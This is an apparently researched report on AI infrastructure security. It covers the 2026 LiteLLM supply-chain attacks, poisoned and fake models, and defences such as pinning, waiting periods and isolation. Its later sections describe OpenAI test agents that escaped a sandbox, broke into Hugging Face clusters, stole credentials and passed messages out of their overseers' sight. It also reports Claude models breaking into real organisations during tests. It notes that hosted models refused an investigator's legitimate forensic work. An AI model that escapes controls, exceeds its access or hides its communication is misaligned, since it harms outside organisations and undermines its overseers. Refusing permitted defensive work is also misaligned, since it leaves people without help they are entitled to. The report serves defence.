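The attack began with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for known flaws, which LiteLLM ran automatically in its build pipeline. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used a Trivy service account to publish a malicious version. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' pipelines. Projects that requested the same label as before then received different code.

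PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that a compromised version of the Trivy scanner exposed a token that could publish LiteLLM releases. The LiteLLM team believes the token was exposed this way but does not present it as proven, and lists its shared build environment among the causes. All the build steps ran in that environment, so Trivy could access the publishing credentials even though it only needed to read code.

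On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the gateway module, while 1.82.8 added a .pth file that ran whenever Python started. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and anything stored in environment variables, where programs often keep their keys to AI providers. It encrypted what it collected and sent it to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the code tried to spread through Kubernetes, software for running programs across a cluster of machines, by starting a privileged program on every machine.

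A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. Their startup file launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. An engineer at FutureSearch, a research company, traced the cause after his laptop froze. Without this bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI longer.

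LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. The longer period fits better with PyPI's count of more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. That many downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 a minute for all versions together.

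Anyone who installed LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version was exposed, as was anyone whose other tools installed it as a dependency. SOCRadar (2026) names the agent framework CrewAI and the experiment tracker MLflow among those tools. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not exposed because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

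In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. SOCRadar notes that, according to the August findings, the exposure began before the two LiteLLM versions were released on PyPI, so the archive is a poor measure of what those versions alone stole.

### The compromise of October 2026

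LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It moved releases to a separate repository, stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI, and began signing its container images. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release. Attackers still published a malicious version on 21 October, and LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" it.

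Early reports of the cause were wrong in part. On the first day LiteLLM suspected that the attackers had used a recently patched flaw to enter an internal server, then found access tokens in its logs. Its root-cause analysis, published on 23 October, replaced that account, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) sets out the chain it describes:

1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental system for running agents. The team noticed and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
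2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attackers used that key to enter the system. There they found a GitHub token that the system used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
3. The attackers added build jobs that sent them further secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could make releases.
4. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers started one with the first stolen token and approved it with the second.

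The build took its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. As a result, the official release contained code that was not in the official repository.

PyPI offered version 1.107.0 from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images were available from 11:46 to 14:20, and the attackers had also given the malicious build general labels such as "latest". Like the March malware, this one ran whenever Python started. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that it looked for cloud and developer credentials, browser logins, and the sign-in files of the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to read the database where a LiteLLM gateway stores its customers' provider keys. A second component regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run.

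About four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they could use. Criminals who get such access run models at the victim's expense. If a stolen key has no spending limit and the thieves use an assumed $500 of computing an hour, a 60-hour weekend costs the victim $30,000.

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports the project's advice not to begin removing the malware by running pip, the standard Python installer, because pip is a Python program and starting it runs the malware again. Users should instead delete the startup files from the command line, and preferably rebuild the whole environment.

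### Downloads and victims

Socket, a company that analyses packages, puts LiteLLM's weekly downloads at about 23 million. A week has 10,080 minutes, so at an even rate:

23,000,000 ÷ 10,080 × 104 minutes ≈ 237,000 downloads

This estimate covers all downloads of LiteLLM, by people and machines, while the malicious version was available, and many of those were of older versions. Wiz used public download data to count about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, 1.107.0.

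| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | 152 minutes | 104 minutes |
| Expected downloads of all versions | 258,000 | 237,000 |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | 119,000 | 49,000 |
| Share | 46% | 21% |

The lower share in October may mean that more users had fixed their versions after March. The evidence is weak because the two counts come from different organisations and the normal rates are averages.

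The number of victims could be higher or lower than the 49,000 downloads. A company whose build system creates a fresh environment for each of 400 test jobs may download the package 400 times, and security researchers and services that copy packages download every new release. But a company can also download a package once, put it in a container image and run the image on 1,000 machines. The PyPI figures also leave out people who got the malware through LiteLLM's own images. The number of working credentials stolen would be a better measure of harm, but only the victims and the thieves can count them.

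### Malware that spreads from package to package

Most malicious packages on PyPI are new projects with names that resemble popular ones. The LiteLLM attacks instead put malware into a package that people already used. According to PyPI, this kind of malware steals publishing tokens from the machines of people who install it, and if those people maintain packages of their own, the attackers use the tokens to infect those packages too. Three days after the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, malicious versions of Telnyx's package appeared and stayed up for three hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traces them to the same exposure through Trivy.

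If each infected package gives attackers working publishing tokens for m others, an attack that starts with one package infects mᵏ more in round k. The tenth round adds 1,024 packages if m is 2, but the outbreak dies out after infecting about two packages in all if m is 0.5. Project maintainers can lower m by keeping publishing tokens off their own machines.

In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official package of Mistral, a French AI developer. The attack was named Mini Shai-Hulud, after a worm that had spread through JavaScript packages the year before. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service instead of using Mistral's package. Removing unneeded dependencies leaves attackers fewer packages to exploit.

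Attackers also compromised a package from Tensorlake, an AI infrastructure company, in October 2026, and hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in November. Microsoft has far more security staff than LiteLLM, so even a large, well-known publisher can release a compromised package. Which defences work depends on whether the attackers bypass the project's release process, as they did with LiteLLM in March, or publish through it, as in October.

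### Pretrained models that run code

A developer that builds on someone else's model downloads its weights, and some file formats for weights can run code when a program opens them. Pickle is the oldest common format for Python models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and one of those instructions calls a named function with given arguments. Legitimate files need this instruction to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run system commands as soon as someone loads the model. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, block most such calls unless the user allows them.

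The safetensors format avoids the problem by holding only numbers and their descriptions. A file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. The format has no instruction that calls a function, so a program reading it only copies numbers into memory. But some model repositories also include Python code that defines an unusual model design, and the loading library runs this code if the user permits it, whatever format the weights are in.

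Model-sharing sites run scanners that search pickle files for dangerous function calls. A scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions will miss a harmful function that is not on the list, or a harmless-looking one that can load more code. Python carries out a pickle file's instructions one by one, so an attacker can put the harmful call first and damage the end of the file. The malware then runs before Python reports an error, and a scanner that tries to read the whole file before giving a result may fail. If a developer has to use a pickle file, it is safer to open it on an isolated machine without credentials or network access, save the weights as safetensors, and use only the converted copy.

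None of this shows whether a model's weights are trustworthy. Researchers at Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open model, to give false historical information in response to particular prompts, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name PoisonGPT. According to SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*, the model passed benchmarks and answered other prompts normally. A safetensors file can hold maliciously altered weights as easily as unaltered ones, and so can an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises an existing model for some task.

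Attackers can also rely on people downloading the wrong model. In May 2026, a fake repository posed as OpenAI's privacy-filter model. Names on a sharing site are easy to imitate, and a high download count doesn't prove that a model is authentic, because people may have downloaded it by mistake or an attacker may have used scripts to raise the count. A developer should follow the link on the original maker's own site, check the account name character by character, and record the exact revision downloaded. SC Media quotes a warning from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, that most models come without cryptographic signatures, so these checks are often the strongest available.

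### Inventory, fixed versions and hashes

A developer first needs an inventory of the packages, models and tools it uses, with their versions and the machines they run on. Some laws now require such inventories, as a later section discusses. An inventory does not block anything, but without one, a company that learns of a malicious LiteLLM release has to search every machine. It must also cover indirect dependencies and short-lived build jobs, because many of the people exposed in March had never chosen to install LiteLLM.

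The next control is to fix, or pin, each version. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in a project, and the installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. PyPI notes that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, does not produce a lock file because it leaves out the hashes. Pinning would have protected users in both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious code came in new versions. It takes little work to set up, but somebody has to review and approve each update.

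Pinning the hash of a particular revision is safer than pinning a version label, which can be moved to new code. The Trivy attackers moved existing labels, so a pipeline that had pinned one received the malware anyway. A pinned hash would have kept the old code. The same applies to container images, as users of LiteLLM's "latest" label found in October, and to models, whose owners can replace the files behind a name.

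Pinned versions still need updating, because flaws may later be found in them. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a safe release. It later disclosed a flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, lists the affected versions as 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Anyone who pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated avoided the malware but was exposed to this flaw.

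### Waiting before taking a new release

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any release younger than a set age, often three days. By then someone else may have found any malware in it. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were removed from PyPI within three hours, so even a one-day waiting period would have protected everyone who had one set. The setting takes almost no effort and also covers indirect dependencies.

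One objection to waiting three days before installing a new release is that if everyone did so, no user would discover malware by installing it until the fourth day. PyPI received 13 reports from users in March, the first 79 minutes after the upload. But PyPI also works with researchers who regularly scan new releases, and reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered the quarantine of the Telnyx package. Scanners examine a release whether or not anyone installs it, so if everyone waited, the benefit would shrink but probably not disappear. A three-day wait does not protect against malware that stays hidden for weeks.

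The more serious conflict is with urgent patching. If attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within 12 hours and a company waits 72 hours before installing any update, the company is exposed for 60 avoidable hours. PyPI therefore advises pairing the wait with a scan for known flaws, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. That exception should depend on a security notice from a source other than the release. Otherwise, an attacker who has taken over a project could label malware as an urgent fix to bypass the wait.

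LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them, arguing that AI agents can turn a public patch into a working attack before users have upgraded. Organisations with access would gain time to test an update, while everyone else would unknowingly keep running vulnerable software. Attackers would not have the patch to study either, so the plan depends on nobody leaking it, and a leak becomes more likely as more organisations receive the fix.

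### Signatures and attestations

A signature shows that someone holding a particular key approved a file. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a file was built, including the repository and build job that produced it. To use one, an installer has to check that the file's hash matches the record, the record's signature is valid, and the repository and build job are the expected ones. Without the last check, the attestation is nearly useless, since anyone can build malware in their own repository and get a valid attestation for it.

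PyPI issues attestations through Trusted Publishing. The build service proves to PyPI which repository and job it is running, and PyPI gives it a short-lived token. The project therefore doesn't have to store a permanent publishing token that malware could steal. LiteLLM did not use this system in March. If it had, and if users' installers had required attestations, the versions uploaded directly to PyPI would have failed the check. Installing packages without this check is still common, which limits the benefit.

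In October LiteLLM did use Trusted Publishing, but it did not stop the attack. The attackers had turned off the protection on LiteLLM's release code and changed what the pipeline built, and the pipeline then signed the result as usual. The signature was genuine, and the record correctly identified LiteLLM's pipeline as the source of the file. Checking a signature therefore cannot establish whether the maintainers wanted a release or an intruder ordered it with their credentials.

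Requiring two people to approve a release should help, but only if an attacker has to defeat them separately. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing any one engineer's token, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting both tokens is 0.25 percent. If one break-in yields both, as at LiteLLM, the chance is still 5 percent. LiteLLM's original rule, which tied approval to one physical laptop, was probably stronger than the two-person rule that replaced it, because the stolen tokens would not have been enough to approve a release. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day.

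Two details might still have revealed that the October release was malicious. The repository name in the container image's build records had the extra hyphen, so a program that required an exact match would have rejected the image. The official source code for 1.107.0 was also clean, as IT-Administrator notes, so anyone who rebuilt the package from that source would have got a different package. In March too, researchers at Endor Labs found code in the packages that was missing from the public repository. Comparing packages with their source is therefore a promising check when an attacker may control the release process. The comparison is easy for plain Python files, but for compiled programs it requires a build process that produces identical files every time, which many projects lack. It would also miss malware that an attacker put in the official source.

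Since November 2026, LiteLLM has signed its releases using the build job's identity instead of a stored key. Attackers can no longer steal the signing key, but they could still take over the build job.

### Narrow credentials and rotation

The October attack depended on a token that let LiteLLM's agent system change anything the organisation owned, though the system only needed to propose code changes. If the token had been limited to proposing changes in one repository, the attackers could only have proposed changes there, and a maintainer could have refused them. Short token lifetimes work well against stolen copies, such as those in the March archive, but they help less when an intruder stays inside the system and can collect each new token as it arrives. Limits on spending and on which models a key can use also reduce the harm from a stolen key.

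Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one. Anyone who ran an affected LiteLLM version has to do this for every credential the machine could reach, because upgrading the package does not invalidate credentials the malware has already sent. Many organisations rotate credentials badly. Almost five months after the March attack, some of the stolen keys still worked even though victims had announced that they had replaced them, according to the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026).

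Replacing credentials by hand is slow. A company with 200 affected machines and 15 credentials on each has 3,000 to replace, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. Finishing within the four and a half hours before attackers first used stolen credentials in October would have taken 111 people. A company that has already automated the process can finish in time, but others should start with the credentials that can publish software, administer the cloud account or read model weights.

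The table applies each control to the LiteLLM attacks and to a tampered or fake model.

| Control | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Tampered or fake model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Finds affected machines | Finds affected machines | Finds where the model is in use |
| Pinned version and hash | Stops it | Stops it | Stops later substitution, not a bad first download |
| Three-day wait | Stops it | Stops it | Helps only if others find the problem first |
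| Signature or attestation | Stops it if the installer requires one | Fails, because the signature is genuine | Exposes an impostor if the real maker signs |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Removes the stolen publishing token | A narrow GitHub token breaks the chain | Limits what code in the file can steal |
| Rotation | Limits use of what was stolen | Cancelling the key exposed in May breaks the chain | Limits use of what was stolen |

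For a company that uses other people's packages, a waiting period and pinning with hashes give the most protection for the effort, since they would have worked against both attacks and do not depend on the project's security. The measures in the last two rows matter most to the projects themselves.

### When a coding agent chooses the package

The March attack reached FutureSearch through a tool that installs software automatically. FutureSearch (2026) records that the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM at 10:52 UTC. At 10:58 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, started one of the company's own tools, which depended on LiteLLM. The startup command fetches the latest dependencies on every run, so it installed the new version without anyone deciding to.

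Frequent automatic installation makes exposure much more likely. The October release was on PyPI for 104 of that day's 1,440 minutes, so a machine that installed the newest LiteLLM once, at a random time that day, had a 7 percent chance of getting the malware. For ten installations at independent random times, the chance was 1 − (1 − 104/1,440)¹⁰, or 53 percent. An agent that builds a fresh environment for every task can easily make fifty installations, for which the chance was 98 percent.

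Agents also choose packages, sometimes badly. A language model sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices which names models tend to invent can register one and wait for an agent to install it. A waiting period does little to prevent this, because the attacker can register the name months ahead. Pinning does not help either if the agent writes the lock file, because the file will contain the malicious package's hash. An agent may also pick an old version with known flaws because that version appears often in its training data.

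The developer should set the waiting period in the installer's configuration, where it applies to every command from a person or an agent, and stop the agent from changing that configuration. Telling the agent to be careful is not enough, because the installer does not enforce the agent's instructions. A stricter arrangement lets agents install only from an internal copy of PyPI that contains approved packages. Adding a new package then requires a person, or at least a separate program that checks the package's age, owner and history. This slows the agent down whenever it needs something new, and the server holding the internal copy becomes a target, as a flaw in OpenAI's package proxy showed.

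Agents that need to try unfamiliar packages should do so in a disposable environment with no valuable credentials. The October malware searched specifically for coding agents' sign-in files, and if an agent can read a company's code and publish its releases, a malicious package it runs can do the same.

Agents can also help detect malicious code. The FutureSearch engineer had no training in security research, but in a single conversation he used Claude Code to investigate his frozen laptop, analyze the malware, and publish a warning. His machine had already run the malicious code before he began.

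## Isolating, patching and monitoring the machines that train and test models

Checks on packages and models will miss some malicious code, and a developer's own agents can write more. How much harm this code does depends on what the machine running it can reach. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models started on one machine at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to several clusters. Both companies have published unusually detailed accounts of how it happened.

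### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and left out the filters it uses in its products. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, and escaped through a flaw in a network service they were allowed to use. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their tasks and looked for them there.

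When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a program called a worker reads it so that others can browse and search it. Hugging Face treated these datasets as harmless data, but they could include settings that controlled how the worker loaded them. The agents wrote settings that made the worker reveal files from its machine and later run their code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls this kind of data processing the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

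The worker held credentials for other internal systems. The agents copied them, took control of the machine running the worker, and found more credentials there. One belonged to a shared account that someone had mistakenly given administrator rights on several clusters, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's technical report by the IT company noze. The agents got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

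Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to its summary, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze gives the number of actions for each day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a base outside it |
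| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face, taking over clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to contain benchmark tasks and solutions. They also read internal records of dataset searches and gained permission to change source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code, and its published packages and container images were intact. Network records rule out bulk copying of the internal database the agents read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

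Hugging Face's defences and the agents' own behaviour both limited the damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), pointed out that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a test mode that simulates an action without carrying it out. Someone with the same access who wanted to destroy the clusters could probably have done so.

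### How the attack was traced to OpenAI

Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. By then, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster. On 19 July an OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of credentials, and staff began stopping the tests.

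The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages in the package service, an internal server from which sandboxes download software. On 4 July heavy agent activity brought that service down. Staff cancelled credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but the people leading the response did not know about the messages. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security research firm, emphasises these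 missed warnings, which seems fair. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must report such behaviour, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Processing untrusted data on machines without secrets

A worker that reads strangers' files needs very little access. A separate service can hold the credentials, fetch one dataset, pass it to the worker and collect the result. If malicious code in the dataset takes over the worker, the attacker can reach only the dataset they supplied. The company destroys the worker after each job and starts a new one for the next.

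Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code in one container take over the machine and the other containers on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker has to defeat another layer of software to get out. OpenAI's agents used a recently published kernel flaw to take over a machine on the company's research network, which is a good reason to run untrusted code in virtual machines.

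Starting a new machine for every job often costs little. If each start takes two seconds and a company processes 100,000 datasets a day, the starts use about 56 machine-hours. At an assumed ten cents an hour, that is less than $6 a day. Engineers' time costs more, because they have to find every place where existing worker machines depend on a credential or a shared disk.

Workers also need isolation from one another. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work alone, but they shared discoveries across separate tests through a service they could all write to. Giving each test a fresh copy of every supporting service, or making those services read-only, would have made this much harder.

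### Credentials inside a cluster

Some programs do need credentials, and the design of those credentials determines how far a theft spreads. The clearest example is the shared account at Hugging Face. Separate accounts for each cluster, each limited to its own task, would have confined the theft. Finding accounts like the shared one requires a list of every account with administrator rights and someone who can explain why each needs them.

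An attacker working at the intrusion's average rate of 163 actions an hour could take about 41 actions with a stolen token that expires after 15 minutes, and about 350,000 with a stolen key that lasts 90 days. A program that uses short-lived tokens has to request a new one before the old one expires, so if the issuing service fails, everything that depends on it soon stops working.

Short token lifetimes don't protect a system if the attacker can issue new tokens. One cluster's stored secrets included the key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens. The agents found it and could then make valid tokens themselves. Such a key belongs in a separate signing service that checks each request and never releases the key.

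Cloud providers also run a local service that gives each machine its own credentials, and containers on the machine can often query that service. The agents obtained machine credentials this way at both companies. Hugging Face has since blocked its containers from reaching the service and tightened its rules about which programs can start in its clusters and with what privileges.

### Limiting outgoing connections

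An intruder needs a way to receive instructions and send results out. The agents ran no server of their own for this. They used paste sites, services that record web requests, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. A filter that blocks websites with bad reputations would have let most of this through, because the sites were legitimate. The safer rule is an egress limit, a restriction on where data may go or how much may leave, that blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list. (Limits on volume matter more for model weights, which are large.)

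Each service on the list is a possible way out of the sandbox. Before permitting one, a developer should check whether a program in the sandbox can store anything there, whether another program can read it, and whether the service can reach the internet. All three were true of OpenAI's package service. A read-only disk of approved packages, attached before the test begins, gives agents the same software without a live connection, but they can't install anything the engineers didn't foresee.

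Blocking web traffic also leaves less obvious routes open. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked web connections but allowed domain name lookups. Researchers at the security company Check Point showed that those lookups could carry data in both directions. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

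### Detecting and reconstructing an automated attack

The recovered actions took place over about 108 hours:

- Average rate: 17,600 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour
- Time for one person to read them at one a minute: 17,600 ÷ 60 ≈ 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks

The average understates the pace inside Hugging Face. The company's own account, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the time inside its infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. About 12,700 actions took place in the 62 hours from Saturday onwards, or 204 an hour, and the rate on Saturday alone was 320 an hour.

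Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and says it discovered the compromise by connecting several of them. According to noze, the company made those connections too late. Several systems had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had marked them as urgent or connected them.

Combining alerts from several detection systems reduces the number of false alarms that staff must investigate. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and five detection systems, and each system raises a false alert on each machine one day in ten. Staff then face 500 false alerts a day. If they look only at machines that set off at least three of the five systems, and the false alerts are independent, about nine machines a day remain. In practice, one software update can set off several systems at once, so the real number would be higher. A language model can help by reading the alerts and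 judging whether they fit a single explanation.

An urgent alert is useful only if someone responds. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. If someone had responded in 15 minutes, the intruder would have taken about 80 actions by then at Saturday's rate. Staffing a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. It is cheaper to have six people take turns being on call for a week at a time.

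After the attack, Hugging Face used language models to read the whole log, reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, so a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest by decoding the messages. Replacing only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

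Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of this work. The team had to submit real attack commands and working exploit code, and the filters on hosted models cannot distinguish investigators from attackers. Providers also can't rely on what users say about themselves, since the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

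A company can prepare for this by installing an open model and testing it on real malicious files before an attack. Eight processors at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $384 a day while in use. Alternatively, the company can get a provider's approval for security work in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

People still have to check the models' results, because models make mistakes and an attacker can plant misleading text in a log. A reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the model misread fewer than about 1 percent of all the actions. At one action a minute, the check takes five hours.

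### Deciding which flaws to patch first

Language models are now finding flaws in AI infrastructure in batches, and staff cannot install and test every fix at once. After the intrusion, OpenAI's models found more flaws in Artifactory, the package service the agents had exploited. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the notes to one Artifactory release credit OpenAI with finding eight catalogued flaws.

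CVSS, the usual severity score, rates how serious a flaw could be in general on a scale from 0 to 10, but the same flaw can be urgent on one machine and nearly harmless on another. Rankiteo, a site that tracks security incidents, describes a flaw (CVE-2026-4372) in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that let a malicious model's configuration file run code. Version 5.3.0 fixed it. A machine that opens strangers' models all day needs the fix immediately, while one that opens only the developer's own models can be updated later.

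Flaws that attackers are already exploiting on machines they can reach should come first. For the others, a team can estimate how much expected loss each hour of work removes:

priority = p × L ÷ h

Here p is the chance that someone exploits the flaw in the next week, L is the resulting loss, and h is the staff hours the fix takes. The values below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Flaw | p | L | h | Priority ($ per hour) |
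|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package service that every sandbox can reach | 20% | $5 million | 10 | 100,000 |
| Model-loading library, strangers' models | 10% | $2 million | 20 | 10,000 |
| Kernel flaw on shared machines | 5% | $5 million | 100 | 2,500 |
| Model-loading library, own models only | 0.5% | $2 million | 20 | 500 |

With 40 staff hours, the team would fix the first two flaws in 30 hours and remove $1.2 million of the $1.46 million in expected loss. It could spend the other ten hours moving untrusted jobs off the machines with the kernel flaw. The estimates are rough, but an error of a factor of two in any one row would not change the order.

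This method can go wrong by treating each flaw separately. An attacker usually needs to be running code on a machine already to exploit a kernel flaw, so exploitation looks unlikely. But a machine that runs agents' code always meets that condition. If p for the kernel flaw rises to 50 percent there, its priority becomes $25,000 an hour and it moves into second place. OpenAI's agents exploited a kernel flaw soon after its publication, so such fixes are urgent on any machine that runs agents' code.

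Configuration mistakes belong in the same queue as software patches. Removing unneeded administrator rights from Hugging Face's shared account would have taken perhaps an hour, with no patch required, and would have blocked the agents' route to several clusters.

Machines that serve models to the public are fairly easy to patch, because others can answer requests in the meantime. A company with 1,000 servers that updates 50 at a time, taking half an hour for each batch, finishes in ten hours without an outage. A training run is harder to interrupt. Stopping 10,000 processors for two hours costs $40,000 at $2 an hour each, even if the developer saves the weights just before stopping. If outsiders cannot reach the training cluster, some fixes can wait for a planned stop, but waiting is risky when agents run code inside the cluster. Prioritizing patches does not protect against zero-days, flaws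 that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, so isolation still has to limit the damage.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The six runs affected three organisations in total and made up about one in every 23,500 reviewed, so a tester who ran the evaluation a few hundred times would probably have seen no break-ins.

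All six incidents took place in an environment operated by Irregular, the testing company, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, though Anthropic had not finished investigating. It also attributes the incidents to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

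*Every credential was a read*, by the access-management company Delinea, notes that some of the attacks relied on weak passwords. According to the news site The State of AI, the intrusions began in April and two of the three organisations had not noticed them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that tests by two outside partners had also gone beyond their intended boundaries, and Meta reported a similar case in Irregular's environment.

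### What the developers changed and what it cost

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Both the intrusion and evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks contributed to these decisions.

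OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, and networks in which taking over one program or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. It also greatly expanded its monitoring. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger models, which read its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the rate of that Saturday in July, agents would take 320 actions over those two periods combined.

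OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors before testing them on it. The larger gap was that OpenAI did not monitor these tests, although it already monitored many training runs and most internal coding agents.

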